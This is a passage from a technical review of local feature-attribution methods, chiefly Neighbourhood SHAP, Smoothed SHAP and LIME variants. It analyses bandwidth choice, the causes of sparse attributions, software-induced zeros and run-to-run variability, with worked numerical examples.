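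To prevent this, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest choosing a bandwidth at which the closest 25% of cases have no more than 75% of the weight. Among the four cases above, a bandwidth of 1 satisfies this rule, but 0.5 does not. The rule does not limit how the weight is divided within the closest quarter. With 2,000 references, one very close case could have nearly 75% of the weight, for an effective sample size below two. If the weight were spread evenly within the closest quarter and within the rest, the effective sample size would be about 857. Both satisfy the rule, so the analyst should also check the effective sample size.

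They also propose plotting the values over a range of bandwidths, from zero to three times the number of features. These plots are probably more useful than any single choice, since some credits in their bike and housing data change sign as the bandwidth changes. Printing the effective sample size under the horizontal axis would help readers see where the left end of the plot rests on a handful of cases. An analyst who reports only one bandwidth should fix the rule for choosing it in advance, because otherwise it is easy to pick the bandwidth that gives the shortest list.

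Distances become less informative as the number of features grows. With m independent, standardised normal features, the squared distance from a typical instance to a random case averages 2m, with a standard deviation of about √(6m). If σ² equals m, a case whose squared distance is one standard deviation smaller than another's has 2.2 times its weight with 10 features. With 1,000 features it has only 1.08 times the weight, so the neighbourhood hardly differs from the whole population. Setting σ to 1 does not help, because with 1,000 features the same difference multiplies the weight by about e⁷⁷, and one case has practically all the weight.

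Ghalebikesabi and colleagues saw signs of this when they used each additive explanation to predict an XGBoost model's output for mixed inputs, giving more weight to reference cases near the instance. Explanations with narrow bandwidths predicted nearby outputs better, as expected, since they were fitted with a similar weighting. The advantage was smaller on datasets with more features, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of measuring distance. They suggest using a distance learned by a random forest, and comparing weighted and unweighted histograms before interpreting the values. The histograms are a quick way to check whether the neighbourhood contains the cases the analyst intended.

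### Fewer off-manifold inputs

Mixing two similar cases is less likely to produce an off-manifold input than mixing two very different ones. Suppose all the data lie on a circle of radius 1 and the instance is at (1, 0). Mixing it with a reference case at (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is 0.41 outside the circle, and (0, 0), which is its centre. If the reference case is only 10 degrees away from the instance, both mixed inputs are within about 0.015 of the circle.

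To test this on real data, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues trained random forest and LightGBM classifiers to tell real cases from mixed ones. They used data on incomes, Boston housing, bike rentals and iris flowers, with ten runs each. The classifiers did significantly worse when the references came from smaller neighbourhoods. The paper concludes that, if the classifiers can recognise the real data, Neighbourhood SHAP relies more on realistic inputs than SHAP or LIME, another popular attribution method.

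This is good evidence that the mixed inputs become harder to detect, though part of the effect is inevitable, because every mixed input approaches the real instance as the reference cases do. A mixed input that is hard to detect can still be impossible. For example, its total debt might differ slightly from the sum of the applicant's separate debts, and a classifier could easily miss this. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also found that narrower neighbourhoods made attributions more robust to deliberate manipulation of the model.

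### Smoothed SHAP

The same paper also proposes Smoothed SHAP, which computes ordinary Shapley values for many cases, each against the whole population, and then averages them with more weight on cases near the instance. The result describes how the neighbours' own predictions differ from the population's, whereas Neighbourhood SHAP explains the instance by comparing it with its neighbours.

The four reference cases above have an average prediction of 6 and, with a bandwidth of 1, a weighted average of 8.62. The ordinary credits for the instance total 10 − 6 = 4, the neighbourhood credits total 10 − 8.62 = 1.38, and the smoothed credits total 8.62 − 6 = 2.62. The neighbourhood and smoothed totals always add up to the ordinary total if both methods use the same cases and weights. The two methods can therefore give very different attributions without either being wrong.

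*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) considers averaging the SHAP totals of nearby training cases, weighted by inverse distance, and adding back the baseline. The result is a weighted average of the model's predictions for those cases. Invented attributions would give the same result as long as they summed to the right total for each case, so accurate predictions from this average are no evidence that the individual attributions are correct.

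Smoothed SHAP is more useful when the instance's values are uncertain. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues give the example of body weight, which varies during the day and depends on the scales. The analyst can set a separate bandwidth for each feature, close to zero for age and larger for weight, so that the average covers the values the person might really have. In one test, they hid the hourly humidity in the bike data and supplied only the daily average. Smoothing reduced the mean squared error of the Shapley values from 291.9 to 287.8, or about 1.4%. When they replaced exact ages in the income data with broad age groups, smoothing reduced the error from 0.0037 to 0.0030, or roughly a fifth.

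Smoothing can also show that an explanation differs from those of similar instances. For one person in the income data, the ordinary Shapley value was positive for age and negative for education. Both signs reversed once the smoothing bandwidth exceeded about 1, so similar people had received the opposite explanation. Smoothing makes attributions change more gradually between instances, but the paper notes that the result may misrepresent the model's behaviour at the instance being explained.

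### Other local references, and other meanings of "local"

Some methods select a few similar cases instead of weighting every case. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger (2025), in *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, choose background rows by their cosine similarity to the anomaly, giving more weight to globally important features. Across five datasets and ten models, they report about 38% less variability in the explanations on average. Some of that reduction comes from using the same background rows on every run, instead of drawing a new random sample each time. Cosine similarity ignores magnitude, so two consumption profiles count as identical if one is double the other.

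A neighbourhood can also be geographic. In *Local Spatial TreeSHAP*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how residents of 779 communities in Beijing perceived their community's resilience after the July 2023 floods. They fitted a separate random forest for each community, using its 50 nearest communities and giving closer ones more weight. When a tree splits on an absent feature, TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree models, normally follows both branches and weights each by the number of training cases that went down it. Zhao and colleagues replaced those counts with sums of the geographic weights, and used the same weights for the baseline.

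This removes an inconsistency, because a model fitted to nearby communities should not be explained against an average that includes distant ones. The baseline was 18.55 for one mountain community and 19.10 for a semi-mountainous one. Two communities with identical features can now receive different attributions because they have different neighbours. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to have similar values, was 66.2% lower on average for the SHAP values than for the original predictors. This result does not show how much the local references contributed, which would require comparing them with global ones on the same forests. The method has had only this one case study.

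For each coalition, Cohort Shapley, from *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019), averages over the real cases that resemble the instance on the kept features, so it never creates a mixed input. In the hiring example it gives the same credits as the conditional version, including some for being male. Neighbourhood SHAP avoids that kind of credit if it weights whole rows.

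Although the L in LIME stands for "local", the method does not necessarily favour similar cases either. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explain that its standard version for tabular data weights an input by how many features it shares with the instance, regardless of how far apart the other features are. For an instance at (1, 1, 1), an input of (1, 1, 10000) gets more weight than (1, 2, 2).

In *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018), the neighbours are features connected in a graph, such as words in a line or pixels in a grid. To compute a word's credit, L-Shapley considers only coalitions of words within a chosen number of steps, and C-Shapley only those whose words are connected. With a limit of two steps, a word in the middle of a sentence has four neighbours, so L-Shapley considers 16 coalitions, however long the sentence is. Both methods save computation and approximate the ordinary Shapley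 value when distant features interact weakly, but they do not change the reference distribution. *Local Shapley* (2026) measures the value of data by dividing credit among nearby training examples rather than features.

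## Finding out why a neighbourhood attribution is sparse

Suppose the ordinary Shapley values for a prediction spread the credit over eight features, while the neighbourhood values put nearly all of it on two. It is tempting to conclude that only those two features matter for cases like this one. That may be right, but a feature can lose its credit in a neighbourhood in three ways:

- Local constancy: the model's output hardly changes when the feature varies within the neighbourhood.
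- Shrinkage: all the credits get smaller as the neighbourhood narrows, and some fall below the analyst's threshold.
- Cancellation: the feature does change the output, but comparisons with some neighbours give it positive credit and comparisons with others give it negative credit, so the average is near zero.

Only local constancy supports the conclusion. All three can occur when the computation is exact, so adding reference cases will not tell them apart.

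### Local constancy

The step function from the previous section returns 2 × x2² when x1 is positive and −x2² otherwise. Its features are independent and standard normal, so the distribution of the neighbours has an exact formula. If the instance's value of a feature is x, the neighbours' values of that feature are normally distributed with mean 2x/(σ² + 2) and variance σ²/(σ² + 2).

With x2 = 2, x1 = 1.5 and a bandwidth of 1, only 4% of the neighbourhood's weight lies on cases with a negative x1, and x1 gets credit only from those cases. The credits are 0.38 for x1 and 3.66 for x2, so x1 has 9% of the total. At x1 = 0.1, nearly half the weight lies on the other side of the step, and x1 has 63%. Ordinary Shapley values give x1 50% at both points. The sparse attribution at x1 = 1.5 is correct, because x1 would have to fall a long way to change the prediction.

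But whether a model is locally constant depends on the size of the neighbourhood. At x1 = 0.1, the output is also constant in x1 for any change smaller than 0.1, so a narrow enough neighbourhood will show no dependence on x1.

| Bandwidth | Credit for x1 | Credit for x2 | Share of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 3.75 | 3.75 | 50% |
| 1 | 4.16 | 2.49 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 4.31 | 1.03 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 94% |
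| 0.03 | below 0.0001 | 0.006 | 0.2% |

With a bandwidth of 0.1, x1 receives almost all of the attribution, and with 0.03, x2 does. Both attributions are sparse and exact, so a claim that a feature doesn't matter locally should say how far the feature is allowed to vary.

Narrowing the neighbourhood can remove credit that a feature receives only because of how the model behaves elsewhere. Amoukou and Brunel (2026) argue in *Regional Explanations* that such credit makes ordinary Shapley values unreliable as local explanations. One of their models has six independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1. It returns x1 + x2 when x6 is negative and x3 + x4 when x6 is positive. At an instance where x6 is −0.5 and the first four features are all 0.5, the prediction uses only x1 and x2, but the ordinary Shapley values are 0.375 each for x1 and x2 and 0.125 each for x3 and x4. x3 and x4 receive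 credit because either may enter a coalition before x6, when half of the reference cases still have a positive x6.

With a bandwidth of 0.3, less than 1% of the weight lies on cases with a positive x6. Features x3 and x4 together then get well under 1% of the credit, and x1 and x2 get the rest. Neighbourhood values are meant to show this kind of sparsity.

Amoukou and Brunel also report how often each method ranked the active features highest. In 50 runs with this model, ranking by ordinary Shapley values identified only 41% of them, which looks too low. An active feature's exact credit is three quarters of its value and an inactive feature's is one quarter, so ranking by exact credit should identify about 80%. Ranking the five features other than x6 at random would identify 40%. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates the flaw they describe, though the flaw is real.

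### Shrinkage

In the same example, the neighbourhood credits for x1 and x2 are about 0.005 each, compared with 0.375 before. In a continuous model, the total credit approaches zero as the neighbours get closer.

In their supplement, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues plot the simplest case, the model f(x) = x with one standard normal feature. With bandwidth σ, the exact neighbourhood value is x × σ²/(σ² + 2). This is a third of the ordinary value at a bandwidth of 1, a ninth at 0.5, and about a two-hundredth at 0.1. The only feature gets all the credit at every bandwidth, so the attribution is no sparser at 0.1 than at 20.

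In a linear model with independent standard normal features, moving from an ordinary to a neighbourhood attribution multiplies every credit by the same factor. Suppose the eight credits in the earlier list came from such a model. At a bandwidth of 0.5, the largest two fall from 0.50 and 0.30 to 0.056 and 0.033. An analyst who counts credits above 0.04 would find four features in the ordinary list and one in the neighbourhood list. The top-two share is still 80%, and the effective number of features is still 2.9.

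Ghalebikesabi and colleagues write that small neighbourhoods "induce regularisation". The effect is closer to ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients but rarely removes any, than to the lasso, a regression method that sets some coefficients to exactly zero.

Converting the credits into shares avoids this mistake but hides their total. At the narrowest bandwidth in the table above, x2 has 99.8% of the credit, but the credits total only 0.006 and the prediction is 8.

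Credits divided by their standard deviation across the features, as in most of the paper's plots, are harder to interpret. If two features have credits of 0.6 and 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the first feature's scaled credit is 6. If the credits are 0.9 and 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.4 and its scaled credit is only 2.25. The first feature's line on the plot would therefore fall even though its share of the credit rose from 60% to 90%.

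The credit of a yes-or-no feature can shrink much faster than that of a continuous one, because a neighbour can't differ from the instance by a small amount on a yes-or-no feature. Suppose a model returns x1 + b, where x1 is standard normal and b is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. At the instance, both equal 1.

| Bandwidth | Credit for x1 | Credit for b | Share of b |
|---|---|---|---|
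| infinite | 1.00 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | below 0.0001 | below 0.1% |

Changing b from 1 to 0 would lower the output by 1 in every row. At the narrowest bandwidth, almost all the weight is on cases with the same b as the instance, and comparing the instance with them cannot show what b does. In data that mixes incomes and ages with marital status and type of employer, a narrow neighbourhood could therefore drop every categorical feature from the list. This is easy to check by computing, for each categorical feature, how much of the neighbourhood's weight is on cases whose value differs from the instance's.

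### Cancellation

Suppose f = 3 × x1 + x2, the features are independent and standard normal, and the instance is (0, 1). Feature x1 gets no credit at any bandwidth, while x2 gets 0.11 at a bandwidth of 0.5 and 0.33 at a bandwidth of 1. The attribution is perfectly sparse by every measure of concentration, but it omits the feature with the steeper slope. A neighbour with x1 = 0.2 gives x1 a credit of −0.6, and an equally common neighbour with x1 = −0.2 gives it 0.6, so the average is zero. Ordinary Shapley values also give x1 zero here.

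A derivation shows when this happens in general, for a smooth model and weights based on whole rows. Let f(k) be the model's slope in feature k at the instance, and let f(kk) be its curvature (second derivative) in that feature. Let s(k) be the slope of the log data density in feature k, which is positive if cases become more common as feature k increases.

1. The weight exp(−distance²/σ²) has the shape of a normal distribution with variance σ²/2 in each feature. If the density were flat, the neighbours would be centred on the instance. Because it slopes, their average displacement in feature k is about (σ²/2) × s(k).
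2. In the value function v(S), only the absent features move away from the instance. Expanding the model to second order gives v(S) ≈ f(x) + (σ²/2) × Σ [ f(k) s(k) + ½ f(kk) ], where the sum runs over the features absent from S.
3. Adding feature j to a coalition removes its term from the sum, whichever other features are present. The credit is therefore the same in every order:

φ(j) ≈ −(σ²/2) × [ f(j) s(j) + ½ f(jj) ]

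The model's slope appears only when multiplied by the density's slope, so a feature that the model uses linearly gets almost no credit wherever the data are evenly spread around the instance, however steep the model's slope is. The data are spread this way at the peak of a bell-shaped distribution, as in the example, and almost everywhere in a uniform one. This is also why x1 and x2 had so little credit left in the model from Amoukou and Brunel.

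The approximation is accurate only for small bandwidths. For f(x) = x at x = 1, a bandwidth of 0.5 gives 0.125 instead of the exact 0.111, while a bandwidth of 1 gives 0.5 instead of the exact 0.333.

Apart from the minus sign, the expression is each feature's part of the usual bias of the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, the amount by which an average over nearby cases differs from the value at the point. The supplement by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues gives a bias formula for Smoothed SHAP that includes the curvature term but not the slope term. By that formula, averaging over neighbours would not bias the estimate of a straight line to this order, but it clearly does when most of the neighbours lie on one side.

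The slope and curvature terms can also cancel. For f = x² with a standard normal feature at x = 0.8, the ordinary credit is −0.36, because the prediction of 0.64 is below the average of 1. The credit is 0.02 at a bandwidth of 1 and exactly zero at a bandwidth of about 1.25, although the model's slope at the instance is 1.6. An analyst who chose that second bandwidth would drop the feature from the list.

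Sign changes of this kind occur in real data. For one hot day in the bike-rental data, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found that temperature had a positive ordinary credit but a negative one in narrow neighbourhoods. The normalised temperature that day was 0.82, and the median was 0.50. Temperature and rentals had a correlation of 0.47 overall but −0.08 among cases within 0.05 of that day's temperature. In the Boston housing data, the percentage of lower-status residents had a negative ordinary credit for one dwelling but a positive one in narrow neighbourhoods. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues reasonably interpret the sign changes as extra detail about the model. But a credit that changes sign passes through zero, and close to the bandwidth where this happens, the list looks one feature shorter than it should.

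LIME, which fits a small linear model to the outputs at altered inputs, can lose a feature in much the same way. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) applied it to the model 10 × x1 − 10 × x2, with eight other features that had no effect. At a bandwidth of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 for x1 and −4.1 for x2. At 0.53, the coefficient of x2 disappeared but that of x1 did not, so the neighbourhood was not simply too small.

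LIME for tabular data records only whether each altered value falls in the same quarter of the data as the instance's value. Its coefficient for x2 therefore compares the average output inside that quarter with the average outside. At one bandwidth, the weighted average of x2 is the same inside and outside, so a linear model gives the same average output in both and the coefficient is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg note that someone could choose such a bandwidth by accident or on purpose.

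Effects can also cancel between coalitions. Amoukou and Brunel explain that adding a feature may raise the output in some coalitions and lower it in others, leaving an influential feature with little or no credit. Suppose a model's output is 0.1 × x3, plus 1 if exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1. Compare the instance (1, 1, 1) with the single reference case (0, 0, 0). Adding x1 raises the output by 1 if it enters before x2 and lowers it by 1 if it enters after. The same is true of x2. So x1 and x2 each get a credit of 0 and x3 gets 0.1, although changing x1 or x2 alone would move the output ten times as far as changing x3.

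The third step of the derivation implies that this second kind of cancellation fades in a smooth model as the bandwidth shrinks, because each feature's contribution becomes the same in every coalition. In models with thresholds or categorical features, the cancellation can persist at any bandwidth.

### The evidence that neighbourhood attributions are sparser

In its main text, *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* supports its claim of sparser attributions mainly with pictures. Neither the paper nor its supplement supports the claim with a Gini index, an entropy or a count of features.

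Ghalebikesabi and colleagues trained a neural network on handwritten digits and explained images that it classified as an 8, with 100 images of 3s and 8s as the background. The neighbourhood version of DeepSHAP gave the most credit to pixels near the strokes, and the researchers describe the ordinary DeepSHAP maps as "less sparse and more blurry". They expected this because the neighbourhood version compares each digit with images that have similar strokes.

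Part of the effect would follow from the comparison alone, since a pixel gets no credit when both images have the same value there. Images with similar strokes agree at most pixels and differ mainly along the edges of the strokes, so comparing them gives sharp maps. This is the same uneven shrinkage as with the yes-or-no feature. A sharp map therefore does not show that the network ignores the other pixels.

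It is also unclear how local these neighbourhoods were. For similar pictures in the supplement, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues give a bandwidth of 78.4, which is 0.1 times the number of pixels (784). If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, two images can be at most √784 = 28 apart, so every weight would be at least 0.88 and the neighbourhood would be almost the same as the whole background. The pixels may have been on another scale, or 78.4 may be the square of the bandwidth, but the supplement doesn't give enough detail to tell.

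A further test used the credits to choose which pixels to blank out in 100 images of an 8, and measured how much the network's log odds shifted towards a 3. The neighbourhood version, whose bandwidth was larger still at 0.25 × 784, produced a slightly bigger shift than ordinary DeepSHAP, but the difference was not significant.

One numerical example in the supplement goes against the claim. The model returns x3 if x1 or x2 is above 1, and 0 otherwise. All three features are uniform between −2 and 2, and each equals 1.001 at the instance. The last column below shows the effective number of features. The last row, added for this report, is an exact calculation for the same design.

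| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, as published | 0.028 | 0.018 | 0.624 | 1.1 |
| SHAP, as published | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.819 | 1.5 |
| Neighbourhood SHAP (σ = 0.5), as published | 0.063 | 0.074 | 0.079 | 3.0 |
| Neighbourhood SHAP (σ = 0.5), exact | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.002 | 2.0 |

The published neighbourhood values are the least sparse possible for three features. They do not match the exact neighbourhood values, though the published SHAP values are close to the exact SHAP values (0.094, 0.094 and 0.813). The published values are averages over ten runs, and the supplement gives neither their standard errors nor the number of references. If each run used 100 references, the default in the supplement's timing tests, whole-row weights would leave an effective sample size of about three, so sampling noise could plausibly explain the difference.

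In both sets of values, using a neighbourhood spreads the credit over more features. Features x1 and x2 both gain credit because the instance lies just above both thresholds, so half of the neighbours have x1 below 1 and half have x2 below 1. In the exact calculation, x3 loses almost all of its credit because its distribution is flat and the model is linear in x3, so its contributions cancel.

The exact values would mislead anyone who read them as the effects of small changes. Lowering only x1 or only x2 would not affect the output, because the other would still be above its threshold. Raising or lowering x3 would change the output by the same amount, yet x3 has 1% of the credit.

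Neighbourhood values should be sparser for models that use different features in different regions, if the neighbourhood stays inside one region. They are not sparser in general. For linear models with independent standard normal features, each feature's share of the credit stays the same, and near a threshold the credit can spread over more features. A proper test would compare the effective number of features with and without the neighbourhood restriction over many instances.

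### Explanations that are too local

Making an explanation more local can eventually reduce every coefficient to zero. *s-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) used LIME to explain a random forest trained on a wine dataset. At the default bandwidth of 0.75, LIME gave a normal-looking list of features. At a narrower bandwidth of 0.1, every coefficient was zero. At 100, the features were in a different order than at the default.

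LIME creates its altered inputs first and weights them afterwards, so with a small bandwidth nearly all the weight fell on the instance itself. A single point cannot show how the output varies, so the fitted model was a constant and its coefficients were zero. An analyst who saw only the zeros might have called the explanation extremely sparse, although they gave no information about the forest.

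Gaudel and colleagues propose s-LIME, which creates the altered inputs at a distance that matches the bandwidth and weights them equally. For a smooth model, the coefficients then approach the model's slopes as the bandwidth shrinks. For 3 × x1 + x2 at (0, 1), s-LIME would return 3 and 1, whereas the neighbourhood values are 0 and 0.11. On a logistic regression trained on Compas, a dataset about criminal reoffending, s-LIME found all the features the model used and LIME found 52%, each at its best-fitting bandwidth.

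Slopes work poorly for models built from decision trees, including random forests, whose output is a series of flat steps with zero slope almost everywhere. Gaudel and colleagues acknowledge that s-LIME then returns zeros at small bandwidths, which are correct but useless, and recommend a larger bandwidth or an explanation made of rules. Neighbourhood values have a similar problem with tree models. A feature gets credit only from neighbours on the other side of a split, and in a narrow enough neighbourhood a random forest's output is constant in every feature.

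A linear fit can also give a feature's attribution the wrong sign near a jump. For the step function, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues show that a local linear model gives x2 a clearly positive attribution when x1 is between −0.4 and 0, although x2 lowers the output there. This happens because the fit includes neighbours from the other side of the step, where x2 raises the output twice as fast as it lowers it on this side.

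Gaudel and colleagues also found that the best bandwidth can differ greatly between inputs to the same model. For three inputs to a deep neural network that classified light curves of stars, s-LIME fitted best with bandwidths of 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, but for a simpler logistic regression the same bandwidth was best for all three. A bandwidth that suits one prediction of a complex model may therefore be far too narrow for another.

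### Telling the causes apart

Three checks separate the causes, and the first two need no new model evaluations. The first is to plot the unscaled credits, their total and their shares against the bandwidth. The second is to measure how much the credits vary when each neighbour is used alone. The third is to replace one feature of the instance with the values it takes among the neighbours, leave the other features unchanged, and record the model's output.

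| Why the credit is low | As the bandwidth narrows | Credits from single neighbours | Output when only this feature changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local constancy | its share falls | near zero for almost all the weight | flat |
| Even shrinkage | all credits fall and the shares stay level | small for every feature | changes a little |
| Neighbours share the instance's value | its share falls | near zero for almost all the weight | changes once it takes a value that few neighbours have |
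| Cancellation between neighbours | stays near zero or crosses it | large, with both signs | rises on one side and falls on the other |
| Cancellation between coalitions | often stays near zero | can be zero | changes |

The plot against bandwidth identifies shrinkage but cannot reliably separate the other causes. The credits from single neighbours separate them better, especially if the analyst averages their absolute values with the same weights. For 3 × x1 + x2 at a bandwidth of 0.5, the ordinary averages are 0 for x1 and 0.11 for x2, but the averages of the absolute values are 0.80 and 0.28, so x1 matters nearly three times as much in a typical comparison. For the step function at x1 = 1.5 and a bandwidth of 1, both averages for x1 are 0.38 because no comparison gives it negative credit. Its low credit is therefore a sign of local constancy, not cancellation.

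These ratios can be compared meaningfully only between features at the same bandwidth. In a smooth model, as the neighbourhood narrows, a feature's average credit falls roughly in proportion to σ² and its average absolute credit roughly in proportion to σ. Cancellation therefore increases for every feature of such a model, and a fixed cutoff for the ratio would eventually flag all of them.

The direct query is needed to detect cancellation between coalitions, which the single-neighbour credits can miss. It should not replace those credits, because a feature may have no effect alone and still matter together with another. In the threshold example from the supplement, changing x1 alone does not change the output, but the output falls to zero if x1 and x2 both drop below 1.

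If the output is flat in the query and nearly all the single-neighbour credits are close to zero, the reason may still be that the neighbours hardly vary in that feature. The analyst should then try values from outside the neighbourhood, such as the other category of a yes-or-no feature. If the output changes, the prediction depends on the feature, and the sparse list shows only how the instance differs from its neighbours.

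## Ruling out sparsity produced by the estimation

Local constancy, shrinkage and cancellation can all make an exact attribution sparse. But most attributions are estimates, and an estimate can also be sparse because a software setting removed features or because random sampling happened to concentrate the attribution on a few. An analyst should rule out both causes before looking for an explanation in the model.

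### Zeros that come from the software

KernelSHAP and LIME both fit a linear model and let the user limit how many of its coefficients are nonzero, as Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023) explain in *Shaping Up SHAP*. With a limit of four, every explanation has at most four features, regardless of how many affect the prediction.

An L1 penalty also produces zeros. It adds a multiple of the sum of the absolute credits to the error that the regression minimizes, which favors small credits. In the simplest case, where the columns of the regression are uncorrelated, the penalty shrinks every credit by a fixed amount and sets credits smaller than that amount to zero. Shrinking the eight-feature list (0.50, 0.30, 0.05, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01) by 0.04 leaves 0.46, 0.26, 0.01, 0.01 and four zeros.

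She objects that L1 penalties shrink the credits of the features they keep, that users cannot easily predict how many features a given penalty will leave, and that the penalty often selects the wrong features when features are correlated. The last objection applies less directly to KernelSHAP. The columns of its regression record which features belong to each coalition, so their correlation depends on which coalitions the software samples, not on how strongly income and debt are correlated in the data.

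Selection can also inflate the credits of the features that remain. Suppose the eight credits come from an additive model, and the software keeps only the two features with the largest credits and refits the KernelSHAP regression to them. If the credits must still sum to 1, the regression splits the missing 0.20 equally between the two, giving 0.60 and 0.40. The top-two share rises from 80% to 100%, and the effective number of features falls from 2.9 to 1.9.

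Hwang and colleagues ran KernelSHAP with a limit of ten features on an arrhythmia dataset with 278 features. Every explanation had exactly ten non-zero credits. Two runs for the same patient and model typically shared only about five of their ten features. The three features with the largest credits differed in about 80% of comparisons. In most of those cases, a feature in the top three of one run had a credit of exactly zero in the other.

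Having the same number of non-zero credits for every instance is a strong sign of feature selection during estimation. Many exact zeros in a single attribution are a weaker sign, because marginal Shapley values are also exactly zero for features the model never uses. The analyst should turn selection off explicitly instead of relying on the default, and record the software version. The analyst should also print the full list of values, because a chart that shows only the largest credits can make any attribution look sparse.

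### Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression

Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression, which She proposes, explicitly limits the number of non-zero values and learns a transformation that makes the contributions add up. Suppose each of two features alone raises a model's performance by 1, and together they raise it by 3. The ordinary Shapley values are 1.5 each. If we replace each gain v with log(1 + v), each feature alone contributes log 2 and the pair contributes log 4, which equals the sum of their separate contributions.

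The method estimates a transformation T of this kind together with the transformed contributions γ(j), by minimising

Σ w(S) × [ T(v(S)) − Σ γ(j) ]²

The outer sum runs over the coalitions, w(S) is the KernelSHAP weight, and the inner sum runs over the features in S. T must be increasing, and at most s of the contributions may differ from zero. Their squares must sum to 1, because otherwise setting everything to zero would give a perfect fit. The algorithm alternates between two steps until the values settle:

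1. Hold the contributions fixed and find the increasing transformation that fits best. Statisticians call this isotonic regression.
2. Hold the transformation fixed and adjust the contributions to reduce the error. Keep the s largest, set the others to zero, and rescale.

She tested the method on simulated data with three relevant features among 10 to 25. It found all three in every run at low and moderate noise. At the highest noise level, it found 81% of them when there were 10 features and 62% when there were 25. These rates don't account for irrelevant features the method also selected. It could select up to 1.5 times the number of relevant features, which left room for at least one irrelevant feature. The method can also find the right features but misestimate how much they contribute. With 25 features and moderate noise, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true contributions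 was only 0.655.

On the Boston housing data, She compared two measures of performance, squared error and a version that penalises large errors less. With ordinary Shapley values, distance to employment centres was a minor feature under the first measure and a leading one under the second. The new method gave nearly the same attribution under both. This agreement, which the paper presents as robustness, follows from the method's design. The second measure ranks the coalitions in the same order as the first, and the fit uses only that order because T can take any increasing shape. The same is true of the paper's comparisons on credit and diabetes data.

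In data on prostate cancer, ordinary Shapley values gave more than 10% of the importance to whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles, and the new method gave it almost none. The paper supports the lower value with two checks. Stepwise regression discards this feature, and its p-value is 0.6 when all the other predictors are present. These checks test what the feature adds to the others. A Shapley value also counts what the feature adds when other predictors are absent, so it can disagree with the checks without either being wrong.

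This method gives a zero to every feature outside the s features that the fit retains, so a feature with a zero may still contribute. If twenty features contributed equally and s were four, sixteen would get zero. When there is no practical reason to fix s, She recommends choosing it with a statistical criterion, which selected four of the twenty features in the credit data. None of these experiments tests explanations of single predictions.

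### Variation between runs

Even with no selection at all, chance can decide which features lead the list. Attributions vary between runs for three reasons:

- Coalition sampling: when there are too many coalitions to evaluate, KernelSHAP evaluates a random selection.
- Background sampling: the software fills in absent features from a random sample of reference cases.
- Retraining: a model trained again with a different random seed may reach similar predictions in a different way.

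Coalition and background sampling cause errors in the attributions for a fixed model. Retraining changes the model, so it matters only if the analyst's claim goes beyond that model.

Background sampling can also create sparsity. When a neighbourhood's effective sample size is close to one, a new background sample may contain a different nearest case and produce a different short list of features.

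Hwang and colleagues measured the variation for five kinds of model on four datasets. They explained each fixed model's predictions with five background samples of 100 cases, and separately retrained the models with new seeds. One model gave a German loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. The top three features were credit amount, existing credits and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in another.

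The table shows how often two runs disagreed for a transformer, a type of neural network, on three of the datasets.

| Dataset | Number of features | Different leading feature | Different top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 6% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 43% | 49% |

In Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about borrowers who fall seriously behind on payments, the leading feature changed across the five runs for 68% of the 9,000 test cases. The researchers evaluated all 1,024 coalitions of the ten features, so the variation came from the background samples. With larger background samples of 1,600 cases, the top three features differed in 19% of comparisons, down from 49%.

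German Credit has 65,536 coalitions, and each run used at most 1,024. Even with the whole training set as the background, the top three features differed in about 9% to 13% of comparisons for the neural networks. This variation comes from coalition sampling. Retraining generally changed attributions more than resampling did on the two smaller datasets and less on the two larger ones.

The credits changed little between runs, but small changes can reorder features with similar credits. Suppose each credit in the eight-feature list has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The second and third features, at 0.30 and 0.05, would almost never swap places, so a list of the top two would be stable. The fourth and fifth, at 0.05 and 0.04, would swap in about 36% of runs, so a list of the top four would often change.

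Runs can agree with each other and still give inaccurate attributions. Hwang and colleagues found that runs agreed much more closely when they replaced the random background with 100 cluster centres. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those for the full training set in 89% of comparisons when they used cluster centres, compared with 6% when they used random backgrounds. The cluster centres are a different reference distribution, so the stable attributions measure something slightly different.

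### Choosing coalitions systematically

Kelodjou and colleagues reduce the randomness of coalition sampling with ST-SHAP. They sort the coalitions into layers, so that those in layer 1 have one feature present or one absent, those in layer 2 have two present or two absent, and so on. With 15 features and a budget of 1,200 coalitions, KernelSHAP evaluates all 30 coalitions in layer 1 and all 210 in layer 2, then draws the other 960 at random from the remaining layers. ST-SHAP uses 910 of those 960 to evaluate all of layer 3 and draws only the last 50 at random, from layer 4.

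ST-SHAP has no randomness left when the budget exactly covers a number of complete layers. In experiments, 20 runs with such a budget always gave the same four features for each instance. With incomplete layers, ST-SHAP was still generally more stable than KernelSHAP. But a fixed choice of coalitions produces the same error in every run, so this stability is weak evidence of accuracy.

They also propose using layer 1 alone, which needs only two coalitions per feature. The method averages each feature's contribution when that feature enters first and when it enters last. These averages may not sum to the total credit, so the method divides the difference equally among all features.

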